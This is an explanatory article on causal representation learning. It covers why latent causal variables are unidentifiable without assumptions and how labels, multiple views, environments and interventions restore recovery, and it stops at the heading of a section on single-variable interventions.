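# Causal representation learning: what its identifiability assumptions require and how far real data meet them

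## What is causal representation learning, and why can it not work without assumptions?

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer, from raw measurements such as images, video or gene expression, which underlying quantities produced the measurements and how those quantities influence one another. Classical causal analysis starts with variables that are already defined, such as income, dose or blood pressure. A camera supplies only pixels, and Moran and Aragam (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, note that intervening on an individual pixel is generally not meaningful. The things a person can act on, such as the brightness of a lamp, have to be inferred from the pixels before anyone can ask what causes what.

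In the university lecture *Causal Representation Learning*, Magliacane (2026) divides the work into finding the causal variables and then learning the causal relations between them. The lecture's example is a picture of three robot fingers and three boxes. The six positions are the variables, and a finger that pushes a box causes the box's position to change.

Neither task can be solved from observations alone. Many different sets of underlying variables fit the same data exactly, and collecting more data of the same kind does not distinguish between them. Every method in the field therefore relies on assumptions about how the data arose.

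### Why anyone wants causal variables

In *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021), Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues set out a programme to build learning systems that discover causal variables themselves. They observed that most research on causality takes these variables as given, while most machine learning ignores causes and looks for patterns in data collected under constant conditions.

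The first reason is to predict the effects of actions. The number of storks in a European country predicts its birth rate reasonably well, but bringing in more storks would not raise it. A statistical model captures this association but cannot predict the effect of the intervention.

The second is to cope with changed conditions. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. Altitude and average temperature are correlated in both countries, but their joint distributions differ because the stations stand at different heights. In the causal direction, the joint distribution splits into the distribution of altitude and the distribution of temperature given altitude. The second part is almost the same in both countries because the same physics produces it. If the joint distribution is split in the other direction, neither part carries over. From this,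 Schölkopf and colleagues drew the *sparse mechanism shift* hypothesis, which says that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in a few causal mechanisms, while the others stay the same. A model built from the right variables would then need only a few of its parts changed in a new setting. Their paper argues for this as a research agenda but does not demonstrate it on learned variables.

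A more practical motive comes from biology. Perturb-seq experiments use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch genes off or on, then measure the expression of many genes in single cells. Moran and Aragam suggest treating a group of genes whose expression rises and falls together as one causal variable, and looking for the causal graph among these groups instead of thousands of separate genes.

### The setting

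The standard model has two stages. In the first, a list of *latent causal variables* Z = (Z₁, …, Z_d), which nobody observes, arises from a *structural causal model*: a directed graph without cycles, plus one equation per variable,

Z_j = m_j(direct causes of Z_j, ε_j),

where the noise terms ε₁, …, ε_d are independent of one another. In the second stage an unknown *mixing function* g turns the latent variables into the observation, X = g(Z). Suppose a lamp shines on a thermometer and a camera photographs both. Brightness is Z₁, temperature is Z₂, the graph has one arrow from Z₁ to Z₂, and g is everything that optics and the camera do to turn the two numbers into an image. The learner sees only images. It must find an *encoder*, a map from images back to estimated variables Ẑ, and also the graph.

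This description already contains assumptions. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) has one of the most general settings, but it still assumes that the number of latent variables is known, that g adds no noise, and that g is smooth and invertible. Invertibility means that an image determines the values of all the variables behind it, which fails when one box is hidden behind another. The setting also assumes that there is a true set of causal variables to find. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that this depends on how one interprets actions.

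An *environment* is a set of data drawn under one fixed condition, such as one laboratory protocol or one season. The distribution of Z differs between environments while g stays the same. An *intervention* changes how chosen variables arise. It is *perfect* if it cuts a variable off from its causes, as when a thermostat takes over the temperature whatever the lamp does, and *soft* if it only alters the dependence, as when a fan weakens the lamp's warming effect. (Usage varies a little: Schölkopf and colleagues reserve "perfect" for setting a variable to a constant, whereas von Kügelgen and colleagues also allow it to take random values, provided its causes no longer matter.)

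### What counts as recovery

The task makes sense only if the model is *identifiable*. Under the strict definition in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023), a model is identifiable if two different parameter settings never produce the same distribution of observations. The paper's example is a computer that simulates a coin toss by drawing a number from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and printing heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so an observer could learn that ratio from endless tosses, but not μ or σ. No estimation method can fix this, because the problem is in the model.

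Strict identifiability is too strong a requirement for latent variables. Nobody can tell from photographs whether a model should represent brightness in watts or in the logarithm of watts, or which variable it should number 1. Researchers therefore ask for identifiability *up to an equivalence class*, which means that all models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the data must agree on the latent variables, except for a stated ambiguity. Three ambiguities are common in the literature, shown here for the lamp and the thermometer.

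| Kind of recovery | What the encoder might return | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Component-wise | Ẑ₁ = Z₂³, Ẑ₂ = 5 − 2Z₁ | order and scale of the variables |
| Affine | Ẑ₁ = Z₁ + Z₂, Ẑ₂ = Z₁ − Z₂ + 3 | an invertible matrix and a shift |
| Block | Ẑ₁ = Z₁ + Z₂³, Ẑ₂ = Z₂ + Ẑ₁³ | any invertible scrambling inside the block |

With component-wise recovery, each learned coordinate is a function of exactly one true variable, so a user can change the temperature in the model without changing the brightness. Affine recovery keeps all the information in a convenient linear form, but changing Ẑ₁ changes a mix of temperature and brightness. Block recovery seems useless with only these two variables, but it helps when there are others. If the camera's angle is a third variable and the encoder keeps it separate from the lamp–thermometer block, a user can at least discard the angle. *A Dialogue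 between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes block recovery as weaker but often more realistic.

Two scores measure recovery in experiments where the true variables are known. The *MCC*, or mean correlation coefficient, pairs each true variable with one learned coordinate, using the best pairing, and averages the absolute correlations. The *R² score* is the share of a true variable's variance that is predictable from the whole learned representation. If brightness and temperature were independent with equal variance, the affine encoder in the table would get a perfect R² with linear prediction but an MCC of only 0.71. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) shows that both scores rest on assumptions of their own.

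### Two normal variables and a rotation

The obstacle to recovery is visible in the simplest case there is. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent standard normal variables. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) · exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

and it depends on the point (z₁, z₂) only through its squared distance from the origin. Now rotate the plane by 45 degrees:

U₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2,  U₂ = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2.

A rotation preserves distances and areas, so u₁² + u₂² equals z₁² + z₂², and (U₁, U₂) has the same density as (Z₁, Z₂). U₁ and U₂ are therefore also independent standard normal variables, even though each mixes the two original variables equally.

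Suppose the data came from X = g(Z), and let U be Z rotated by 45 degrees. If a second mixing function g′ rotates its input back by 45 degrees and then applies g, then X = g′(U) for every observation. A model that generates the images from Z through g and one that generates them from U through g′ therefore assign the same probability as each other to any given dataset. Any other angle would work as well, so there are infinitely many such alternative models.

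Statisticians have known this for decades as the rotation problem of factor analysis, the linear method that psychologists use to look for a few traits behind many test answers. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain the problem by counting. A zero-mean normal distribution is fully described by its covariances, and n variables have only about n²/2 of them, too few to determine the n² unknown entries of the mixing matrix. The researchers also point out that popular deep generative models, such as variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks, have the same problem because they usually start from independent normal latent variables.

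### Why linear mixing of non-normal variables escapes

If Z₁ and Z₂ are uniform instead of normal, the points (Z₁, Z₂) fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation stands the square on its corner. The rotated coordinates U₁ and U₂ are uncorrelated but dependent, because when U₁ is near its maximum, the point lies near the right-hand corner and U₂ must be close to zero. An analyst who requires independent components can therefore reject the rotated version.

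*Independent component analysis* (ICA) uses this idea to recover independent sources from linear mixtures. It works whenever at most one source is normal. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) explains this using the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, by which two linear combinations of independent variables can be independent of each other only if every variable that appears in both is normal.

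Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof for smooth densities. After standardising the data, the only thing left to determine is an orthogonal matrix A, that is, a rotation or reflection. Suppose both the sources and their mixtures are independent. The logarithm of the joint density of the mixtures is then a sum of one-variable functions, and all its mixed second derivatives vanish. Written out, this condition makes the matrix

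Aᵀ · diag(second derivatives of the sources' log densities) · A

diagonal at every point. For a normal source the log density is a parabola and its second derivative a constant. If all the sources are standard normal the middle matrix is a multiple of the identity, A cancels, and every rotation passes. For non-normal sources the second derivatives vary, so one can pick a point where they all differ. At that point the expression is an eigenvalue decomposition with distinct eigenvalues, which is unique up to the order and sign of its eigenvectors. A can therefore do no more than reorder the sources and flip their signs. Scale remains open as well, because doubling a source and halving its column in the mixing matrix leaves the data as they were.

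### Why nonlinear mixing does not escape

Photographs are not linear functions of lamp settings, and non-normality, which makes the sources recoverable when mixing is linear, is not enough when mixing is nonlinear. The French statistician Darmois published a counterexample in 1952. Hyvarinen and Pajunen generalised it in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) and showed that, without limits on the mixing function, there are always infinitely many solutions.

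The construction is similar to a paediatric growth chart. Age and height are strongly dependent in children. If we replace each child's height with its percentile among children of the same age, the new number is independent of age, because the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every age. The steps for any two observed variables X₁ and X₂ are as follows.

1. Replace X₁ by its percentile, Y₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). Whatever the distribution of X₁ was, Y₁ is uniform between 0 and 1.
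2. Among all cases that share the same value of X₁, replace X₂ by its percentile within that group, Y₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁). Within each group Y₂ is uniform between 0 and 1.
3. Since Y₂ has the same distribution in every group, knowing X₁ gives no information about it. Y₁ and Y₂ are independent.
4. Stretch Y₁ and Y₂ separately to give them any distributions one likes, including those of the true sources.

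With more variables, the procedure replaces each new variable with its percentile given all the earlier ones. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) likens this to Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, which turns a set of vectors into perpendicular ones. The procedure produces independent components and an invertible map that reproduces the data from them, all without using the true sources.

For example, suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we observe X₁ = Z₁ + Z₂ and X₂ = Z₂. If the sum X₁ is some number s below 1, then Z₂ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and s, so its percentile is Z₂/s. The construction therefore returns a rescaled version of the sum and, for sums below 1, the share Z₂/(Z₁ + Z₂). These two components are independent, but each depends on both sources, so neither recovers Z₁ or Z₂.

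The mixing in this example was linear, and linear ICA would have recovered Z₁ and Z₂ because it considers only linear functions of the observations, which excludes the share. Once the encoder may be nonlinear, the total and the share fit as well as the true Z₁ and Z₂. Z₁ and Z₂ were recoverable in the linear case because the functions were restricted and the variables were not normal, while independence by itself contributed very little.

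The Darmois construction also doesn't give a unique solution. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that reordering the observed variables changes the solution. One can also apply any invertible transformation to the data first, and the first transformed variable then qualifies as a "source". *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, on independence alone, any observed variable could count as an independent component. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022) lists a second family of false solutions, which come from *measure-preserving* maps. These maps, which include the 45-degree rotation, move points around the latent space without changing the overall distribution.

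### Causal dependence makes matters worse

So far the latent variables were independent, which is the one property ICA searches for. In causal representation learning they influence one another, so ICA can no longer rely on that property, and we must also determine the graph of these influences.

In the lamp example, we can suppose that brightness Z₁ is standard normal after standardisation and that temperature follows Z₂ = 0.6·Z₁ + 0.8·ε₂, where ε₂ is standard normal noise. Their joint distribution is then normal with correlation 0.6. It is symmetric in the two variables, so the reversed model, in which temperature comes first and Z₁ = 0.6·Z₂ + 0.8·ε₁, fits just as well. The two models differ only in their predictions about actions. If someone sets the brightness to 2, the first model predicts an average temperature of 1.2 and the second predicts no change from 0. This ambiguity exists even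 when brightness and temperature are directly observed, because data from a single environment generally identify the graph only up to a class of graphs that imply the same conditional independences.

When the variables are observed only through a mixing function, a learner can fit the data with another wrong model, which von Kügelgen and colleagues call the spurious ICA solution. Each latent variable is a function of the noise terms, so the image is too. The learner can therefore treat the noise terms as the latent variables, absorb the causal equations into the mixing function, and report a graph with no arrows. In the example, the learned "variables" would be the brightness and ε₂, the part of the temperature that the lamp does not explain. The learner cannot count on finding even the noise terms, because nonlinear ICA is itself unidentifiable.

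Non-normal noise does help when the variables are observed. In the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model (LiNGAM), the observed variables satisfy X = BX + ε, where the matrix B contains the causal strengths. ICA recovers the matrix I − B, but with its rows in unknown order. With two variables and one arrow, I − B has ones on the diagonal and exactly one zero off the diagonal. Swapping the rows would put that zero on the diagonal, so only one order is possible, and it determines the direction of the arrow.

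The argument fails when the variables are observed only through a mixing matrix G. The observations are then X = G(I − B)⁻¹ε, and ICA recovers only the product G(I − B)⁻¹. For any other acyclic B′, the matrix G′ = G(I − B)⁻¹(I − B′) gives the same product. Every acyclic graph therefore fits the data, even in the linear non-normal case where ICA succeeds.

Some ambiguity is harmless, since the numbering and scale of the latent variables are arbitrary. Von Kügelgen and colleagues aim for component-wise recovery of these variables and a graph that is correct once the variables are renumbered to match.

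### The 2019 impossibility theorem and the 12,000 models

For some years, many deep-learning researchers ignored these results. They sought *disentanglement*, a representation in which changing one true factor changes one learned coordinate, using unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues challenged that work with a theorem and a very large experiment in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018; presented at a major conference in 2019).

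The theorem applies to any set Z of two or more independent latent variables with a density. It shows that infinitely many invertible maps f give f(Z) the same distribution as Z while making every coordinate of f(Z) depend on every coordinate of Z. The proof extends the rotation argument to variables that are not normal. It converts each variable to its percentile, which is uniform, and then converts the percentile to a standard normal value. An orthogonal matrix with no zero entries rotates these values, which mixes them without changing their joint distribution. Reversing the two conversions then restores the distribution of Z. Therefore, for any encoder that is disentangled with respect to Z, there is an equally good model of the same images, with latent variables f(Z), for which the encoder is entangled.

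Locatello and colleagues were careful to say that this result rules out success only on *arbitrary* data. Real images may have structure that happens to favour the true factors, and a particular network may be biased towards them. Their later *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem does not account for such structure. Experiments had to test whether the methods of the time benefited from it.

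The study trained more than 12,000 models, which took the equivalent of about two and a half years of computing on a single graphics processor. It tested six methods, all VAEs with an extra penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. Each method ran at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds (the starting values for the random parts of training) on seven sets of simple images, such as small shapes, toy cars and coloured objects. All models had the same architecture, optimiser and number of latent dimensions. The study then used six disentanglement scores to compare the results with the true factors.

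The random seed affected the scores more than the choice of method did. On average, the method explained 37% of the variance in the scores, the method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the seed explained the rest. A good run with a poor setting often scored higher than a poor run with a good one.

The good runs were also hard to recognise without labels, because quantities that can be computed without them, such as reconstruction error, showed no consistent relation to disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues also tested whether good settings transferred, by counting how often the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly picked model. It did so 80.7% of the time with a new seed but the same dataset and score, 59.3% with the same score on a different dataset, and 54.9% with both changed, which is little better than chance. Models with higher disentanglement scores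 did not reliably need fewer labelled examples in later tasks, although this had been one of the main promised benefits of disentanglement.

The experiment tested six older methods on toy images, with penalty strengths fixed in advance, and Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that a different range of settings might have changed some rankings. None of the six methods had a guarantee of identifiability. Still, the experiment is consistent with the theorem. If several explanations fit the data equally well, one would expect the random seed to strongly influence which one a network learns, and unlabelled data to offer no way to tell them apart. Locatello and colleagues recommended that researchers state openly which assumptions or supervision their methods rely on.

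### What restores recovery

A second look at the rotated normal variables shows what kind of help is needed. Add an environment in which the variance of Z₁ is 4 instead of 1, while Z₂ stays as it was and the two remain independent. The covariance of U₁ and U₂ is half the difference between the variances of Z₂ and Z₁. It was zero before, and it is now −1.5. The 45-degree impostor passes in one environment and fails in the other. All the known remedies work in this manner, by adding a requirement that the true variables meet and the false ones do not. Drawing on the strategies in Magliacane's lecture and the constraints that Li and colleagues tabulate, one can sort them by the information they call for:

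- Limits on the functions or distributions, such as linear mixing of non-normal sources. In linear factor models it also helps if each latent variable has at least two *anchor features*, meaning observed quantities that depend on it alone.
- A label attached to each observation, such as the environment or a class, given which the latent variables are independent. Zhang, in *Causal Representation Learning*, sums up the gain: independence alone is too weak, while conditional independence is strong enough. The distributions must also differ between labels in enough ways, a requirement called *sufficient variability*.
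- Several views of the same thing, or pairs of observations between which only some of the variables changed.
- Interventions on the latent variables, with or without knowledge of which variable each one hit.
- Sparsity, where each variable, action or intervention directly affects only a few latent variables, or each latent variable leaves its mark on a distinctive set of observed ones.
- Order in time. If the sources are independent of one another at every time lag, and each depends on its own past, there are many more independence conditions to satisfy than in a shuffled dataset, and the Darmois construction no longer meets them all.

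## What can be recovered from labelled groups of data or from several views of the same thing?

Two of these remedies, labels and multiple views, work even if nobody knows which latent variable changed. Methods that use labels rely on differences between the groups of data, while methods that use multiple views rely on what stays the same across them.

### Groups in which the variables are independent

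Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, gave the first rigorous proof that a type of VAE can be identifiable. Their *identifiable variational autoencoder* (iVAE) differs from an ordinary VAE in that the distribution of the latent variables depends on an observed label u. The mixing function can be any function that never maps two latent states to the same image, and it may add noise. Given the label, the latent variables must be independent, and each must have a density of the form

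p(z_i | u) ∝ Q_i(z_i) · exp[T_i1(z_i)·λ_i1(u) + … + T_ik(z_i)·λ_ik(u)].

This is an *exponential family*. The T's are fixed functions of the variable, called sufficient statistics, and the λ's are parameters that depend on the label. A normal variable whose mean μ and variance σ² both change has k = 2, with statistics z and z² and parameters μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). If its mean stays at zero and only the variance changes, k = 1 and the statistic is z².

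With n latent variables and k parameters for each, the theorem requires nk + 1 label values. One of them serves as a reference. Subtracting its parameters from those of each other label gives the nk columns of a square matrix L, which must be invertible. For five normal variables whose means and variances both change, L is a 10 × 10 matrix, so the data must contain 11 labelled groups.

The proof shows why L must be invertible. Suppose a second model, with latent variables Ẑ, fits the data equally well. The two models then give every observation the same log density under every label. Subtracting the equation for the reference label removes all terms that depend on the observation alone, including those from the mixing function. This leaves nk equations,

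Lᵀ T(z) = L̂ᵀ T̂(ẑ) + b,

where T(z) lists the nk statistics of the true variables. If L is invertible, one can solve for T(z) and obtain T(z) = A·T̂(ẑ) + c, so the true statistics are a linear function of the learned ones plus a constant. If L is not invertible, some of the equations are redundant and at least one combination of the true statistics remains undetermined.

If two normal variables, z₁ and z₂, have mean zero and their variances in three groups are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), the equations determine z₁² and z₂² separately. If the variances are instead (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the equations contain only the sum z₁² + z₂². A rotation preserves that sum, so the 45-degree rotation fits all three groups. Sufficient variability therefore depends on how the groups differ as well as how many there are.

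Component-wise recovery requires more than a linear relation between statistics. In the first example, the relation is z₁² = a·ẑ₁² + b·ẑ₂² + c. Since z₁² is never negative and reaches zero, a and b cannot be negative and c must be zero. If a and b were both positive, z₁ would be zero only at the origin and would have the same sign everywhere else, but a normal variable takes both signs. So either a or b must be zero, and z₁ depends on a single learned variable. Khemakhem and colleagues prove component-wise recovery for smooth mixing functions if k is at least 2, or if k = 1 and the statistic both rises and falls, as z² does. If only the means of normal variables change, the statistic is z itself, and z₁ = a·ẑ₁ + b·ẑ₂ + c remains possible with both a and b nonzero, so recovery is at best affine however many groups of this kind are added.

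In a simulation with five latent time series, Khemakhem and colleagues used 40 time segments of 1,000 observations each as labels. The iVAE reached an MCC above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE and two disentanglement methods failed to recover the variables. The simulation drew the parameters for each segment independently at random, which makes L invertible almost surely. Real labels may be less helpful. For example, if the labels are seasons and the parameters all rise and fall together in fixed proportions, every column of L is a multiple of the same vector, and data from more seasons cannot make L invertible.

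A suitable dataset also needs enough observations in each group to estimate its distribution, and an instrument that works the same way in every group. The observations must be continuous. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed that the theorem also covered discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof, so the theorem gives no guarantee for counts. The most restrictive condition for causal work is that the latent variables are independent within each group. If the lamp warms the thermometer, brightness and temperature are dependent within every group, and the theorem does not apply.

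### Groups in which the variables influence one another

*Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) drops the independence condition for linear models. In its setting, the causal graph and the linear mixing X = GZ are the same in every environment, while the causal strengths and noise levels may all change at once. The noise terms must be independent, at most one may be normal, and no two may have the same distribution. ICA on a single environment recovers only a product of the mixing matrix and the causal strengths, but one can compare the products from several environments.

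For each environment, ICA finds a matrix in which each row computes one latent variable's noise term from the observations. The noise is what remains of a variable after subtracting the influence of its direct causes, so this row is a weighted sum of the row that would compute the variable itself and the rows that would compute its direct causes. The weights differ between environments. If a variable has no causes, its row therefore points in the same direction in every environment. If it has one direct cause, its rows from the different environments span a plane, and with p direct causes they span p + 1 dimensions.

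The algorithm, LiNGCReL, counts these dimensions. It starts with a variable whose rows all lie on one line, removes that direction from the other variables' rows, and looks for the next variable whose remaining rows lie on one line. To find a variable's direct causes, it removes the earlier variables' directions one at a time and checks which removals lower the dimension. The noise distributions must differ so that the algorithm can match each variable's rows across environments.

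Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the graph is identifiable if there are at least as many environments as latent variables and the causal strengths vary enough. For a variable with p causes, this means at least p + 1 environments whose strengths do not all lie on a common line, plane or hyperplane. However, if a variable has one cause whose effect is equally strong in every environment, its rows stay on one line and it looks like a variable without causes. The example of altitude and temperature in Austria and Switzerland has this problem, because the effect of altitude is almost the same in both countries. Such stability is useful for prediction but makes the causal link harder to detect here.

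Even when the graph is correct, some variables remain mixed. In the lamp example, the rows for temperature spread over a plane that contains the directions for brightness and temperature, and we cannot tell which direction in that plane is temperature. If we add a heat-sensitive sticker whose colour depends only on the temperature, the rows for colour spread over a plane that contains the directions for temperature and colour. The two planes share only the temperature direction, so temperature is now identifiable, but colour remains mixed with temperature.

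In general, a variable can stay mixed with any of its direct causes that also directly affects all of its children. A variable with no children can stay mixed with all its direct causes. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that no method can remove this *surrounded-node ambiguity* in their setting, even if each environment is a soft intervention on one variable. In the sticker example, a perfect intervention on the colour would remove the ambiguity, because it would make colour independent of temperature.

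In simulations with 160 random models with five, eight or ten latent variables, LiNGCReL recovered the exact graph about 80% of the time. With finite data, the rows are noisy, so the algorithm needs a threshold to decide how many dimensions they span. Jin and Syrgkanis report that the results are quite sensitive to this threshold.

Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, replace the linear mixing with any smooth invertible function. They recover the full graph, and the variables up to the same surrounded-node ambiguity. Each latent variable must equal a function of its direct causes plus normally distributed noise, and the functions may differ between environments. A second version of the theorem also lets the causes affect the noise level. Neither version requires knowing which variables changed in which environment.

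Their proof looks for a *sink*, a variable that affects no other. A sink Z_i enters the log density of the latent variables only through the term

−(Z_i − f_i(direct causes))² / (2σ_i²).

Differentiating this twice with respect to Z_i gives the constant −1/σ_i², so any further derivative is zero. A variable with children also appears in its children's functions, and if those are nonlinear, the further derivatives are generally not zero. One can therefore find a sink, identify its direct causes, set it aside and repeat. Earlier work that used only second derivatives could in general find which variables are related but not the direction of every arrow.

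These extra derivatives raise the number of environments the theorem requires to at least 3n + 3e + t − 2s + 1, where n is the number of latent variables and s the number of sinks. The counts e and t are the links and triangles in an undirected graph that joins two variables if they are dependent given all the others. The formula gives 26 environments for a chain of five variables and eight for the lamp and thermometer alone. A study with five sites would have too few for either.

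The functions must also change between environments and cannot all be linear, since their third derivatives would then be zero. Jin and Syrgkanis assume linear functions and non-normal noise, so neither theorem is a special case of the other. Ng and colleagues first claimed that their result was stronger, but dropped the claim in a revised version from April 2026. They tested their method only on simulated data with three latent variables. It recovered the first two without mixing and the third mixed with its direct causes, as expected from the theorem.

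### What two views have in common

Suppose someone photographs the lamp and thermometer twice in quick succession from different angles. Brightness and temperature are the same in both photographs, and only the camera angle differs. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, call the shared variables *content* and the changing ones *style*. They train an encoder g on pairs of views x and x̃ to minimise

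E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x)).

The first term is small if the encoder gives both views nearly the same output. A constant output would minimize this term, so the second term rewards high entropy, which means outputs spread evenly over their allowed range. That range is a unit cube with one dimension per content variable.

The first term forces the encoder to use content alone, because an encoder whose output depended on the camera angle would give different outputs for the two views in some pairs. The second term forces it to keep all the information about the content, because a smooth function that spreads the content evenly over the cube must be invertible. Von Kügelgen and colleagues use the Darmois construction to show that such an encoder exists. This construction produced false sources in nonlinear ICA, but that is not a problem here because the theorem does not require the output coordinates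 to be the true variables.

This result is also block recovery, for the same reason. If an encoder returns brightness and temperature, the two can be scrambled in any invertible way and then rescaled to fill the cube evenly. The scrambled encoder still gives both photographs the same output, so it satisfies the training objective equally well. The latent variables may depend on one another in almost any way, and content may influence style, but style cannot influence content, because a change in style would then change the content too.

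The theorem requires pairs in which the content is exactly equal, and every style variable must change in some of the pairs. If the camera never moved, its angle would count as content. In simulations with five content and five style variables, the R² score for content was between 0.98 and 1.00. The score for style was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. The higher score is consistent with the theorem, because content helps to predict style when style depends on it.

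Artificial views often change variables they are meant to keep fixed. Researchers commonly make a second view by cropping an image or distorting its colours. Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested this on rendered images of three-dimensional objects with known latent variables. When they changed only the hues inside the simulator, the learned representation predicted the spotlight's position with an R² of 0.91. When they distorted the colours of the finished images, the R² was 0.17, although a change of colour should not affect position.

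### Views that each show only part

Two views that each depend on all the latent variables are rare outside photography. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who has several medical examinations. An X-ray may show a broken bone, an MRI scan may show damage to nearby tissue, and a blood sample may show an infection. Each view then depends on only some of the latent variables, through its own mixing function, which needs to be invertible only in those variables.

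Any group of two or more views identifies the block of variables that all of them share. The paper's main example has six latent variables and four views, which depend on variables 1–5; 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6; 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6; and 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The first two views share variables 1, 2, 3 and 5. Adding the third reduces the block to 1, 2 and 3, and adding the fourth reduces it to 1 and 2. More views therefore give smaller blocks, but only if they overlap in different ways. Every view depends on both 1 and 2, so comparing views cannot separate them. Variable 3 can be separated from 1 and 2 only if it is independent of them.

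A first version of the method would need separate encoders for every combination of views. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using one encoder per view and learned switches that select the coordinates each combination shares. Training also finds the size of each shared block by making the blocks as large as possible among the solutions that fit. To use the method, a medical dataset must link several measurements of the same patient, so X-rays from some patients and blood samples from others would not be enough. The patient's condition must also stay the same between measurements.

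### Pairs from before and after an action

Several views of an unchanged state make it possible to separate what is shared from what varies, but not to identify the individual variables inside a block. *Weakly supervised causal representation learning* (Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues, 2022) recovers each variable separately, along with the causal graph, from pairs of observations taken before and after an intervention. Each intervention targets at most one variable, and the learner does not know which. The intervention must be perfect and give its target a random new value. Every variable must be the target in some pairs, and within each pair the noise terms of all non-target variables must stay the same.

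In the lamp example, someone sets the lamp to a random brightness between two photographs. The temperature also changes, but only through the lamp's usual effect, because the temperature's own noise term stays the same. With n latent variables, describing the state before the intervention takes n numbers, and describing the state afterwards takes only one more, the new value of the target. The pairs of photographs for each target therefore lie on a surface of n + 1 dimensions, and different targets have different surfaces. The learner can use this to group the pairs by target without labels, although it cannot determine the targets' names.

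Because the interventions are perfect, the target's new value is independent of the state before the intervention. Any other model that fits the data must have a matching variable whose new value is also independent of that state. If that variable were a mixture of brightness and temperature, its new value would still carry information about the old state, so it must be a function of one true variable alone. Once the variables are identified, the effects of the interventions determine the graph.

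Such pairs are hard to get. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of visually complex scenes, notes that earlier work on paired data often assumes the same noise in both observations. Jin and Syrgkanis object that collecting such data requires direct control of the latent variables. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that video of a person or robot acting on a system may come close. Two frames from just before and just after someone touches the lamp might qualify, but a draught that cools the thermometer between them would violate the same-noise assumption.

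Training can fail even when the assumptions hold. Brehmer and colleagues first tried a model that learned the variables and an explicit graph together, but it could get stuck on a wrong graph. Their second model, which represents the graph only implicitly, was easier to train and recovered the variables and the graph in simple simulated images, including images of a robot arm operating connected light switches.

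### Invariances that need not be causal

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati et al., 2024) shows that 30 earlier results are special cases of one theorem about block recovery. The encoder must keep all the information about a block of variables, and its output must have the same *invariance* that the true block is known to have. For two photographs of the same state, the invariance is that the values are equal. Between two environments, it can be that the distribution of the variables an intervention does not affect stays the same. In a time series, it can be the way some variables depend on the previous time step.

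The theorem also requires that the invariance fails for any function that depends on a variable outside the block. This requirement plays the same role as sufficient variability, because the encoder could include any outside variable that did not change noticeably. The variables outside the block are generally not identifiable, although they can be if they are independent of the block.

This kind of recovery does not require the change to be a real intervention. To test this, Yao and colleagues simulated a chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃ and applied what they call a "nintervention". They replaced Z₂ with random values from a new distribution but let Z₃ continue to respond to the old values of Z₂. No physical action on Z₂ would do this. The distributions of Z₁ and Z₃ stay the same, however, and an encoder trained to match them recovered Z₁ and Z₃ as a block, with R² scores of 0.863 and 0.872, compared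 with 0.065 for Z₂. The experiment used only three variables and three replacement distributions, but one example is enough to show that such recovery is possible.

Someone choosing assumptions therefore needs to establish first what stays the same across which observations, and whether everything else really changes. This matters more than whether the data count as "interventional" or "counterfactual". For example, Yao and colleagues used videos of ants in groups of three to estimate how a chemical affects grooming. The dataset's creators had found that existing multi-view and interventional methods did not fit it. Yao and colleagues instead assumed that the relation between the relevant features of the video and grooming is the same in every recording, and penalised a classifier if its error differed between recordings. With a suitable penalty, the average bias in the estimated effect fell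 from 100% to 20% of the true effect in one of the two settings they tested. The method needs human labels for grooming in some of the videos, and they did not check whether the classifier had recovered any latent variables.

Yao and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover proofs in the style of nonlinear ICA with labels, such as the iVAE's. Those proofs rely on how the distributions change, so a user has to know that the changes are varied enough, even if no group of variables stays the same.

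Learning the graph often does require causal assumptions. In the simulated chain, the new values of Z₂ have no effect on Z₃. An analyst who mistook the replacement for a real intervention would wrongly conclude that Z₂ does not cause Z₃, even if the encoder had correctly separated Z₁ and Z₃ from Z₂.

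## What do interventions on single variables add?

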